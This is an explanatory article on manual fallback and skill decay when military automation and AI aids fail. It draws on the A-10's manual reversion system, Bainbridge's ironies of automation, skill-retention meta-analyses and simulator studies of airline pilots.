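# Manual fallback and skill loss when military automation and AI aids fail

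## What manual reversion means and what it demands of a crew

Manual reversion means going back to doing a task by hand, or with simpler equipment, after automation had been doing it. Pilots use the phrase more narrowly. In many modern aircraft, the control stick commands hydraulic actuators, which use pressurized fluid to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail against the airflow. Most of these aircraft cannot fly if the fluid drains away, but a few also have a mechanical linkage from the stick to the surfaces. A pilot who falls back on that linkage is flying in manual reversion.

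Military crews now also rely on automation to navigate, aim, sort radar tracks and plan. These aids can break, and an enemy can jam or deceive many of them. The term "manual reversion" can easily be extended to crews doing this work themselves when that happens.

### The A-10

The A-10 Thunderbolt II is an American attack aircraft built to fly low in support of ground troops, within reach of guns and missiles. Gray (1982), in *Manual Reversion Flight Control System for A-10 Aircraft*, describes two hydraulic systems, each with a pump on its own engine. If one system fails, the pilot keeps powered control of the elevators, the ailerons and one rudder, but if both fail, the pilot has to control the aircraft through cables. Kim Campbell, who flew the A-10 in combat, explained in an interview with Hush-Kit, *Flying & Fighting in the A-10 Thunderbolt II* (2021), that cables and pulleys run from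 the stick to the wings and tail, where they move small tabs on the control surfaces. The airflow against a tab then moves the whole surface.

In normal flight the actuators absorb the force of the air, and the resistance in the stick is artificial. In manual reversion the pilot immediately feels the real forces through the stick. Gregg Montijo, another A-10 pilot, says in Roza's *How an Air Force A-10 pilot pulled off a miracle landing* (2022) that it is as if the stick were in "quick-setting cement".

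The U.S. Air Force's public fact sheet, *A10 Thunderbolt II*, says the manual system lets pilots fly and land without hydraulic power. That is true, but the service's own testers had been much less comfortable with it. Gray quotes a 1973 flight-test report that called the workload of a manual landing "unacceptable" and a 1976 report that found the landing possible, but only with excessive workload. The Air Force taught the system in the classroom. Pilots did not try it in the air until they reached an operational training unit, and then only a little, because flying that way was so hazardous.

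Gray put twelve combat-ready A-10 pilots in a simulator for 24 flights each over two days. They averaged 450 hours in the aircraft, and all had some experience of manual reversion in the air. They lost one engine in every flight, along with one hydraulic system in half of the flights and both in the other half, which put the aircraft in manual reversion. Nobody crashed when only one hydraulic system failed. In manual reversion, the pilots averaged 0.83 crashes each over their first six such flights (ten crashes in total) and 0.08 over their last six (one crash).

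So qualified pilots could not reliably do the task at first, but they improved a lot with a couple of days' practice. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator, which gave them only a narrow outside view in half of the flights. Gray ran no statistical test on the crash counts, and the trials ended after two days, so we don't know how long the skill lasted.

Campbell needed that skill on April 7, 2003, when a missile hit her A-10 over Baghdad. In Haag's *Pilot brings battle-damaged A-10 home safely*, an official Air Force account, she says she lost all hydraulics instantly and the aircraft rolled left and pointed at the ground. After several procedures failed, she switched to manual reversion and the aircraft began to climb. According to Roza, she had done some manual flying in training but no manual landings, which the checklist said to "attempt only under ideal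 conditions". She had about an hour to get used to the controls on the flight back to Kuwait, where she landed with no speed brakes, wheel brakes or steering.

Campbell's landing shows that the fallback can work. But people retell stories like hers because they are rare, so her landing is poor evidence of how often the fallback would work. She told Roza that when she later tried the landing a few times in simulators, "they weren't all successful".

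### Beyond the flight controls

A degraded mode is a state in which a system still works but with some of its functions lost or unreliable, such as an A-10 flying on one hydraulic system. A fallback mode is the equipment and procedure that a crew is supposed to use once an aid has failed. On the A-10, this means the cables, the tabs, the switch and the checklist.

Other military jobs also have manual fallbacks. A navigator without satellite positioning goes back to maps, instruments and, in some services, the stars. The U.S. Army Research Institute's *Fire Commands for the M1 Tank*, a set of training booklets, covers "degraded mode gunnery" in a separate section from precision gunnery. If the laser rangefinder is out, for instance, the crew has to find the range another way. An air defence crew whose software stops labelling radar tracks must judge which ones are hostile from their height,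 speed and heading.

When AI decision aids that search intelligence, suggest targets or help draft plans fail, people have to do the reading and sorting themselves. There may be no backup equivalent to an aircraft's control cables. The volume of work may be a bigger problem than its difficulty, since an analyst may know how to answer a query by hand but not have time to answer all the queries that arrive in a day.

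### Absent, jammed or deceived

An aid can fail a crew in three ways, and each makes a different demand.

An aid can simply be absent, because it is broken or the unit never received one. The crew knows this and can plan around the gap, so the main question is whether they can do the work unaided. An aid that runs on a distant server is absent whenever the network link goes down, and one that a company provides is absent if the company withdraws it or the government forbids its use. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out its products, so users had notice. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) said that staff were afterward doing some searches of large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, instead of with Anthropic's model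 Claude.

Jamming, which drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it, gives no warning. The crew can tell that the signal is lost because the display goes blank or an alarm sounds, but this happens in the middle of a task and at a moment the enemy may have picked. The crew has to take over quickly, as it does after sudden battle damage. Campbell called the hit "pretty obvious -- it was loud".

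Spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as true, is worse because the aid appears to work normally while giving wrong information. Before anyone can take over, someone has to question what the aid shows, usually by checking it against a source that the enemy cannot fool in the same way. The crew must then work out how long the aid has been wrong and what they have already done based on it. A crew that has learned to expect deception may also make the opposite mistake and reject an aid that is right.

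Ordinary faults can also go unnoticed. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller may keep correcting for a developing fault, so that operators see no trend until it is beyond control. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which is what a spoofer aims to prevent. When an instructor switches the aid off in an exercise, the crew rehearses losing the aid or having it jammed, but gets no practice at distrusting a display that looks normal.

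### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Her paper is only a few pages long, and most later work on manual takeover addresses some part of it.

She begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator must do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which leaves two jobs: watching the automation and taking over when it cannot cope.

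People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer is there to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

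Crews get worse at taking over manually when they don't practise, because of skill decay, the loss of a skill through disuse. Bainbridge says that physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to correct and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After long enough spent monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. The loss depends on the retention interval, which is the time between last practising a skill and needing it or being tested on it. How fast skills fade over that interval varies considerably with the kind of task.

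Knowledge fades too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

When automation returns a task to the operator, something has probably gone wrong, and the task is harder than usual. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be neither. This leads to her last irony, that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the greatest spending on training.

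Bainbridge still wanted automation to handle failures that unfold within seconds, reliably and without human takeover. Where a plant can shut down cheaply, she wanted it to do so automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, and for such cases she suggested that operators might "buy time" with overlearned responses, meaning ones they have kept practicing after they can already perform them correctly. She also proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was not feasible.

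Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited it with case studies from three fields and found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested how automating targeting affects pilots' monitoring of their instruments. Twelve pilots in a simulator followed a flight path, monitored lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. In some trials a computer did all of the targeting, and in others it found the target and left the pilot to fire. The pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept the firing decision than when they only supervised. They were civilians and the trials lasted a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence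 about months of routine supervision, but it is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

### The chain a fallback depends on

For a fallback to work, the crew must notice the failure, take over in time, and then perform the task. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of crews notice, 90% of those take over in time, and 80% of those perform the task well enough. The share of crews that succeed is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.68. Nearly a third would fail, even though the success rate at each step is at least 80%.

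The weakest step also determines where training helps most. If the enemy spoofs the aid and only 40% of crews notice, the product falls to 0.29. Raising manual skill from 0.80 to 0.95 then increases it only to 0.34.

Whether an operator notices a problem depends as much on the machine as on the operator. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Defense Department, gives the hypothetical example of a radar operator who keeps missing a certain kind of threat. The radar may not detect the threat, or the software may misclassify it, treat it as not needing an alert, or give the wrong kind of alert. The operator may also overlook a good alert.

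Switching to manual control can itself be dangerous. A 1974 report that Gray quotes found that the A-10's manual system had its most significant deficiencies when pilots switched to it at high speed and the nose pitched unacceptably. Gray's pilots had the most trouble keeping control when the failure happened during a hard turn.

The relevant measure of how well a crew performs the task is return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does a task just after the automation doing it stops. It can be much lower than the same person's score after a morning of manual practice. Bainbridge mentions that plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a crew taking over from a failed aid has no time to do this.

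Two conditions are outside the chain, and if either fails outright, the rest hardly matters. The first is that fallback equipment exists and works. Roza notes that the A-10 is one of the few aircraft that can fly at all without hydraulics. Operators also need fallback displays. Bainbridge passes on a suggestion that control rooms should wire their main displays directly, so that operators still have them when the computer fails.

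Developmental testing takes place during design, to find and fix faults and to check a system against its specification. It can establish that the cables move the tabs. Operational testing puts typical users in realistic conditions to judge whether the system works in its mission, so it would show whether an ordinary pilot can land the aircraft in manual reversion on a bad day.

Manual reversion also requires enough people to do the work by hand. Pilots in Hancock's simulator strayed further from their flight path when they did the targeting themselves than when the computer helped, so a task that returns to the crew takes attention from their other tasks. If the service cut the crew when it installed the automation, the people who could have taken on the extra work are gone. Campbell was alone in her cockpit and told Haag that "all I could concentrate on was flying the jet". Her flight leader,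 in another A-10, inspected the damage from outside and went through the checklists for her.

He could do so because his own aircraft was sound. When software fails, a neighbour who might have helped may have lost the same aid. Sparrow and colleagues warn that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time across a whole force.

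## How skills fade when they are not practised

Gray's A-10 trials ended too soon to show how long the pilots' improvement in manual reversion would last. Researchers measure how well a skill lasts by training people to a set level, keeping them away from the task for a retention interval, and testing them again. Psychologists have done this since the early 1900s, at first with themselves as subjects. Most of the experiments used laboratory tasks and intervals of days or weeks, whereas a soldier may go a year or more between learning an emergency drill and needing it.

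### How much people lose

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the best-known summary, pooled 189 results from 53 articles that had measured performance before and after a period without practice. It expressed each loss as an effect size, calculated by subtracting the average score at the end of training from the average at the later test and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. With an effect size of −1, someone who finished training in the middle of the group would later score better than only 16% of the group did at the end of training.

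Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day (−0.01) and a large one after more than a year (−1.40). But about half of their results came from intervals of a week or less, and only 2% from intervals of more than a year.

Tatel (2023) repeated the analysis in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, using studies from the same period but keeping only skills that involve physical movement. This excluded tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. The table shows both sets of effect sizes, with the number of results for each in brackets. Tatel's breakdown of the 1998 results differs slightly from the headline figures above.

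| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, movement skills scored on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days (Tatel: 7 days or less) | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
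| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the 1998 results, the loss after about ten days is larger than the loss after a year. People do not regain a skill by waiting, so the difference probably arises because researchers tested different tasks at different intervals. Most of the first-week loss is absent from Tatel's column, which suggests that memorised material accounted for much of it. Beyond six months, both columns show a loss of at least one standard deviation, though from very few results.

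Tatel then added the research published since 1998, bringing the total to 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources, and fitted a straight line to the losses. For tasks scored on accuracy, the effect size after t months without practice is roughly −0.25 − 0.08t. The unrounded line gives −0.72 at six months and −1.18 at twelve.

Suppose 90% of a group pass a test at the end of training, and their scores follow a bell curve whose width stays the same. The average score at that point is 1.28 standard deviations above the pass mark. After six months it falls to 0.56 above, and about 71% would pass. After twelve months it falls to 0.10 above, and about 54% would pass. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of the analysis, reports that people had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months.

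These averages are a poor guide to any particular skill. The length of the interval explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% between speed results. Wang's 2010 meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss (−0.38) and no clear linear relationship with time, but it included no intervals longer than 180 days. Tatel also found that accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, so the averages may overstate the loss on a typical military task.

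### The forgetting curve

Memory researchers usually describe forgetting with a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. The power law of forgetting is one such curve:

R(t) = R(1) × t^(−b)

Here R(t) is performance after t weeks, R(1) is performance after one week, and the exponent b is larger for skills that fade faster.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of soldiers can do a drill one week after training and that b is 0.2. The share falls to 78% at two weeks, 68% at four and 54% at thirteen. At 26 weeks it is 0.90 × 26^(−0.2), or about 47%, and by the end of the year it is 41%. The share falls by 12 percentage points in the second week but only 6 in the second half of the year.

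Each time the period without practice doubles, the share of soldiers who can do the drill falls by the same proportion, about 13%. If the unit instead lost 13% of its remaining capable soldiers every week (exponential decay), fewer than 3% could do the drill by week 26.

With the same 90% at one week, an exponent of 0.1 leaves 65% at 26 weeks, and an exponent of 0.3 leaves 34%. A unit that tests its soldiers only at the end of the course cannot tell which to expect. It needs results from at least two later dates, preferably from different soldiers on each date, because the first test also gives soldiers practice.

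The power law is still a reasonable model for a single drill, provided that the exponent comes from tests of that drill. Tatel's straight line seems to contradict it, but a line through results from hundreds of different tasks cannot show how any one skill fades. Curves fitted no better than the line for speed, or for tasks scored on speed and accuracy together. They did fit better for accuracy, but Tatel rejected them because they implied that people at some point improve without practice. Even so, the line for accuracy starts at −0.25 rather than zero, which is consistent with a rapid early drop.

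### Procedures and control

People lose skill at some parts of a job faster than at others. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer showed this for instrument flying (flying by the gauges without looking outside) in an experiment they reported in 1960 and published in a journal in 1971. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, reports that the researchers gave one group five training trials and another ten, and tested both after 120 days. People lost more of the procedures than of the tracking, the continuous work of keeping the aircraft where it should be. Emergency procedures were among those that declined most. The group with ten trials did better throughout.

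Other experiments that Gawron describes also suggest that people retain continuous control skills longer than procedures. Sitterley and Berge (1972) tested people on flying a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit and on its emergency procedures. Continuous control declined only moderately in the first three months, while performance on procedures had declined strongly after one month. Fleishman and Parker (1962) found almost no loss on a complex tracking task until after the fourteenth month. But control can fade too. Cotterman and Wood (1967) had twelve test pilots repeat a simulated lunar landing after gaps of 4 to 13 weeks, and the pilots were less likely to succeed after the longer gaps.

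One likely reason for the difference is that a continuous task gives constant cues. A pilot who sees the nose drift up pushes it down. Nothing on the instrument panel prompts the fourth item of a checklist, and a pilot who forgets it may be unable to go on to the fifth. Continuous tasks also involve far more repetition. Tatel points out that this makes the comparison less fair than it seems, because someone taking a tracking test is practising throughout.

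The meta-analyses disagree on whether procedures fade faster than continuous skills. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on continuous tasks (−1.04) than on tasks with a fixed sequence (−0.71). They attributed this to the fact that most of the continuous tasks in their sample were cognitive, since people lost more on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75). Wang found slightly smaller losses on continuous tasks. In Tatel's data, the two kinds of task declined at the same rate when researchers scored accuracy alone. So the evidence that procedures fade first is good for flight and spaceflight simulators, but weaker as a general rule.

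A pilot in manual reversion must carry out the procedure for switching to the cables and then hand-fly the aircraft. A written checklist helps if the pilot has forgotten the procedure and has time to read it. Sorting radar tracks or reading intelligence reports without decision aids is mostly cognitive work, so crews who rely on these aids will probably lose more skill.

### Overlearning and test conditions

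Overlearning, which means continuing to practise a skill after learning it, is one of the oldest remedies for skill decay. In a meta-analysis cited by Tatel, Driskell and colleagues (1992) found that it improved retention by a moderate 0.63 standard deviations. Gawron describes an experiment in which Melnick (1971) taught students to balance on an unstable platform. Some stopped once they had learned to do it, while others did up to twice as much practice again. Four weeks later, the students with the most extra practice had kept the skill better than those with none.

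Arthur and colleagues found little evidence that overlearning helps. However, 87% of the studies they analysed did not report enough detail to work out how much overlearning had taken place, so the finding is almost no evidence either way. Tatel suspects that the real benefit comes from practising until a skill is automatic, which few trainees do. Soldiers who repeatedly assemble and disassemble their weapons are an exception.

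The benefit of extra practice may also wear off. Gawron describes an experiment by Ammons and colleagues (1958) in which students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. After two years without practice, the two groups performed equally well. In a study of simulated space missions by Youngling and colleagues (1968), with gaps of up to 120 days, people trained for 60 trials lost twice as much skill as people trained for 120 trials. These results suggest that extra practice can protect a skill for months but may not protect it for years.

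How much people appear to have forgotten also depends on how they are tested. Holt, Schreiber and colleagues (2011), in *Examining Operational Skill Decay*, note that Arthur and colleagues found less decay when the test resembled the training. Familiar surroundings provide cues that help people remember what to do. A pilot who learns to handle a hydraulic failure in a simulator, in level flight, with an instructor announcing the fault, will probably do better when retested under those conditions than in combat. A good simulator score may therefore overstate how much of the skill the pilot could use in combat.

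The measured loss also depends on whether a test scores accuracy or speed. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of −1.02 on tasks scored for accuracy but only −0.33 on tasks scored for speed. People can trade accuracy for speed, so a crew that works as fast as it used to may be making more mistakes, which an examiner who only times the drill would miss.

### Evidence from working pilots and soldiers

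Gawron reviews several studies of military personnel outside the laboratory. Vineberg (1975) tested 200 soldiers at the end of basic training and again six weeks later, and found an average decline of 18 to 26%. Wilson (1973) had 15 naval aviators make simulated carrier landings. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those who were current, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. That fits a pattern in which skill loss slows over time, but with so few aviators the study could easily have missed a real difference between the one-year and two-year groups.

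Occasional flying did not fully preserve the skills of pilots who had moved to other jobs. Caines and Danoff (1967) compared pilots whose job was flying with pilots who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more deficiencies in everything from takeoff to bombing, and the deficiencies were greater among those who had flown this way for two years or more. Pilots had the most trouble with tasks that required them to take in a lot of information quickly while controlling the aircraft. A crew taking over from a failed aid is likely to face the same demands. The study did not randomly assign pilots to jobs, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

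Holt and colleagues studied F-16 pilots at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Arizona. They were worried about combat tours on which pilots fly long, uneventful patrols and rarely use most of their skills. But the pilots they tested had not been on such tours and were continuing their normal duties and training.

Teams of four pilots spent five days fighting air battles in networked simulators. They took a test at the end of the week and another when they returned three or six months later. Of the 27 teams that signed up, 18 provided complete data, 11 after three months and 7 after six. None of the measures of mission outcome changed significantly between the two tests, including how many enemy strike aircraft the pilots stopped and how many of their own side the enemy shot down.

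On five of the measures of how well teams kept their distance from enemy aircraft, the three-month teams got worse by 7% to 42%, while the six-month teams improved by 23% to 59%. If time without practice had caused these changes, the six-month teams should have done worse.

Holt and colleagues "strongly suspect" that skills did decay and that the study failed to detect it. They give several reasons why it might have:

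- The sample was small.
- The pilots were experienced, averaging 930 hours in the F-16.
- By the end of the training week nearly all missions succeeded, so a pilot could get somewhat worse and still get full marks.
- Some teams may have prepared for their return visit.
- The pilots kept practising in between.

The researchers asked the pilots to log their activities each week, which might have shown how much they practised, but no pilot completed the full log.

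These are good reasons not to conclude that fighter skills last six months without practice, but they are not evidence that the skills faded. The study measured what Holt and colleagues call residual decay, the loss that remains after ordinary work and training have made up for some of it. Its results may be reassuring about experienced pilots who keep flying and training normally, but they cannot show how an uneventful tour affects skills, and pilots who rely on automation every day could still lose particular manual skills.

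### Predicting the loss

Asking crews whether they still feel able to do a task may tell a commander little about whether they can. Gawron cites a study by Hollister and colleagues (1973) in which private and commercial pilots' assessments of their own skill bore no relation to how well they flew in three test flights. Military researchers have developed two tools that estimate skill loss in other ways.

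The User's Decision Aid, a U.S. Army Research Institute method from 1985, estimates how well soldiers will retain a task without requiring their test scores. Someone who knows the task answers ten questions about it. The questions cover whether soldiers have a written aid and how good it is, how many steps the task has, whether their order is fixed, and whether the equipment shows that each step has worked. They also cover time limits, mental demands, the number and difficulty of the facts to remember, and the physical skill required. The answers earn points, and a table converts the total into the percentage of soldiers who should still be able to do the task after a given number of months without practice. A unit can then schedule a refresher before that percentage falls below its standard.

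The Institute based the method on soldiers' test results in ordinary army tasks, and reported that its predictions agreed well with the performance of other soldiers. This supports using the method for short drills with definite steps, which soldiers either complete correctly or do not. It gives much weaker support for using it on continuous control or on judging an unclear radar picture. Some of the scoring may not carry over to other tasks either. The method is based on the assumption that people forget tasks with more steps sooner, whereas Tatel found that skill declined more slowly on tasks with more components, perhaps because people train for longer on complicated tasks. The method also predicts a percentage for a group, so it cannot identify which soldiers have forgotten.

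The Air Force Research Laboratory's Predictive Performance Equation uses a person's or team's own record of practice and scores. It starts by calculating the strength of a skill:

M = N^c × T^(−d)

N is the number of times the person has practised, and T is the time since those sessions, with recent sessions counting for more. The exponent c sets how fast the person learns, and d sets how fast they forget. The second half of the equation is the power law again. If c is 0.1 and d is 0.2, doubling the number of practice sessions raises M by about 7%, while doubling the time since practice lowers it by about 13%.

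The equation goes further than the simple power law by letting d depend on how the person spread out their practice. Sessions with long gaps between them produce a smaller d and slower forgetting than the same number of sessions crammed together. A second formula turns M into a predicted score between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − M)/s))

The prediction is 0.5 when M equals the threshold τ, and s sets how sharply the prediction rises as M passes τ. The user fits the equation to past scores, then uses it to predict scores for different future dates and practice schedules.

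The laboratory's researchers have tested the equation mainly against memory experiments, where it reproduces the benefit of spaced practice well. They have also applied it to training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In both settings, people practise the same task repeatedly and get a score each time. A crew that tries its fallback mode once a year produces too few scores to fit the equation reliably, and the equation's success with word lists and CPR is only indirect evidence that it would work for such a crew.

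### Relearning

People usually relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. In an early experiment that Tatel describes, the psychologist Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then regained the skill much more quickly than he had acquired it. Another experimenter retested his own typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80.

Researchers often express the benefit of earlier training as savings, the share of the original training that a person no longer needs. If someone needed ten trials at first and four to get back to the same level, the savings are (10 − 4)/10, or 60%. A 1972 review by Gardlin and Sitterley, which Gawron quotes, found that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the original number of trials. Seltzer and McBrayer (1971) found that private pilots whose skills had lapsed needed about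 50 minutes of ground instruction and two and a half hours in the air to regain proficiency.

Skills probably come back quickly because forgetting does not erase everything. Tatel describes two long-standing theories of skill decay, one in which the memory of a movement weakens over time and another in which later learning interferes with recalling it. If interference is the cause, much of the skill remains, and a reminder or a first attempt may be enough to bring it back. Even a weakened memory gives a person something to build on, and someone who once knew how to do a task doesn't have to work out the method again.

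Many experimenters report an average over several attempts, which can make a fallback look better than it is because people relearn as they go. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt of a retest badly and then gets the next nine close to the hole. The golfer's average looks fine, but a crew whose aid has just failed may get only one attempt. In 122 of Tatel's results, people scored better after more than a week away than they had at the end of training. Relearning during the test may explain some of these results, and Tatel warns that the average estimates of decay may therefore be too low.

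How much relearning helps therefore depends on whether the failure leaves time to practise. The Pentagon staff who were losing Claude had time to get used to manual searches again. In Sitterley and Berge's experiment, people regained full proficiency after five warm-up runs. A squadron could fit these in before deploying if it knew it would be without an aid. A crew jammed in the middle of an attack has no time to warm up. Campbell had time to get used to her damaged A-10 before landing it, but not before pulling it out of its dive.

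## What years of automated flying do to pilots' manual skills

Most people in the experiments on skill decay stopped doing a task altogether, but many military operators work every day while a machine does part of their job. An airline pilot may have landed a Boeing 747 yesterday but not navigated by radio beacon for ten years, so the retention interval is one day for the first skill and ten years for the second.

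Airline pilots are the best-studied group in this position, and their automation comes in layers. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates how to steer and displays a cue that the pilot can follow by hand. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each new leg automatically, while another computer monitors the instruments and engines for faults. Pilots say they are flying on raw data when they switch off the autopilot and flight director and steer by the basic instruments.

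### Taking the automation away

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, removed these layers one at a time. They used a NASA Boeing 747-400 simulator to test 16 pilots who flew that aircraft for US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, 623 of them in the past year. Each had to do all the flying, while a second pilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but never pointed out mistakes.

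All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in raw-data flying and beacon navigation early in their careers. Eleven still sometimes switched off the autopilot for practice while keeping the flight director on. Only two ever switched off both, and none practised navigating by beacons alone.

The researchers first tested hand control while the flight management computer still handled the route. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went far enough off course to push the needle to the end of its scale. During arrival, pilots missed 8% of their speed assignments with all the automation on, 23% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 15% on raw data. The differences were not statistically significant. On the final approach on raw data, one pilot drifted too far sideways and two drifted too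 high or too low.

Pilots did worse on the missed approach, the climb away from the runway when they cannot land. They missed 2 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and 12 of 32 on raw data, so the odds of an error were nine times as high on raw data (12/20 versus 2/30). (The paper's text swaps the two conditions, but its results table is correct.) Casner and colleagues concluded that hand control was rusty but mostly intact.

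The pilots then had to fly without the flight management computer, navigating with VORs, radio beacons on the ground that give an aircraft its bearing. A pilot tunes in a beacon, sets a course, notices when the aircraft arrives and sets up the next leg. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error.

The pilots had not forgotten how to work the equipment, since 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. They went wrong when they had to keep track of the flight:

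- Four pilots failed to begin a descent to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart. They missed five such altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.
- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, and passed at least two nautical miles to the side of the point where they should have begun the missed approach. Three others announced that point at least three miles too early or too late.
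- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading on the missed approach.

"You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. The computer's map display normally supplies it ready-made.

For the last part, the researchers secretly disabled the fault warnings and made instruments give false readings. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

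| Response | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | False airspeed on every display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but twelve (75%) followed the slow altimeter off their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. All five who did not check those altimeters made this error, but so did seven of the eleven who did. The paper does not report when each pilot spoke up, and some may have done so only after the altitude alert sounded, which would make their noticing less impressive.

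False airspeed was a harder problem because no display showed the correct speed. Pilots then have to set a nose angle and engine power that they know will keep the aircraft flying safely. Fifteen of the 16 instead followed the false reading until the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, warned them that the wings were close to losing lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots had at most two warnings, and the other half had four to 13. Some pilots said their airlines at least sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest in any of the three failures.

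### Mind-wandering

Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots could keep their cognitive skills by following the computer closely, and would lose them if their minds drifted. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time with the automation on, 12% when steering by hand with the flight director, and 7% on raw data.

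Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed reading was false (0.76). Mind-wandering was associated with about 31% of the variation between pilots in navigation errors and 58% in stall warnings (the squared correlations). With so few pilots, the true correlations could be quite different, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.09 to 0.83 for navigation errors and 0.42 to 0.91 for stall warnings. Mind-wandering did not correlate significantly with errors in hand control.

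These results fit the idea that pilots lose skill over the years when they supervise the automation inattentively. They fit equally well with the simpler explanation that a pilot who was tired or distractible that day would both daydream more and make more mistakes, without having lost any skill. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure how closely pilots monitor the automation in their normal work and then test their skills later.

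### Weak skills or lost skills?

The 747 experiment had no measurement of how well the 16 pilots navigated by beacon twenty years before, and no comparison group of pilots who still used beacons every week flying to the same unfamiliar airport. It therefore shows that skills the pilots no longer practised were weak, but it did not measure whether those skills had declined.

A decline is still likely, because all the pilots had once qualified to fly on instruments, and a candidate who descended below the minimum altitude or flew the wrong heading would normally fail the test. The pattern also matches the experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who did test people before and after a gap, but it gives no basis for estimating how fast the pilots' skills faded.

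Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, credits the 747 experiment with finding that cognitive skills declined by about 30% over four months without practice. Casner's team did not measure such a decline, and the four months appear to come from its description of the Mengelkoch experiment. Using the figure in an exponential model, Leonidov calculates that skill will drop below 80% of its starting level, the minimum he accepts, after about two and a half months. An airline that used this result to schedule training would be relying on a rate of decline that nobody had observed.

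### How much recent practice matters

Hand-flying can go wrong even in an airworthy aircraft. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an Airbus A321 crew who decided to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands airport in England in good weather. They had not selected the right mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. When they noticed, they switched it off and continued on raw data. They still had enough distance to recover, but the pilot let the speed drop too far and the tail struck the runway.

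Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline in a simulator straight after their annual licence check. They flew an approach and a missed approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. An examiner judged that 78% flew to the standard the airline wanted and 22% were only tolerable. All the pilots had just passed the check and spent hours in the simulator, so a surprise test would probably have found more weak pilots.

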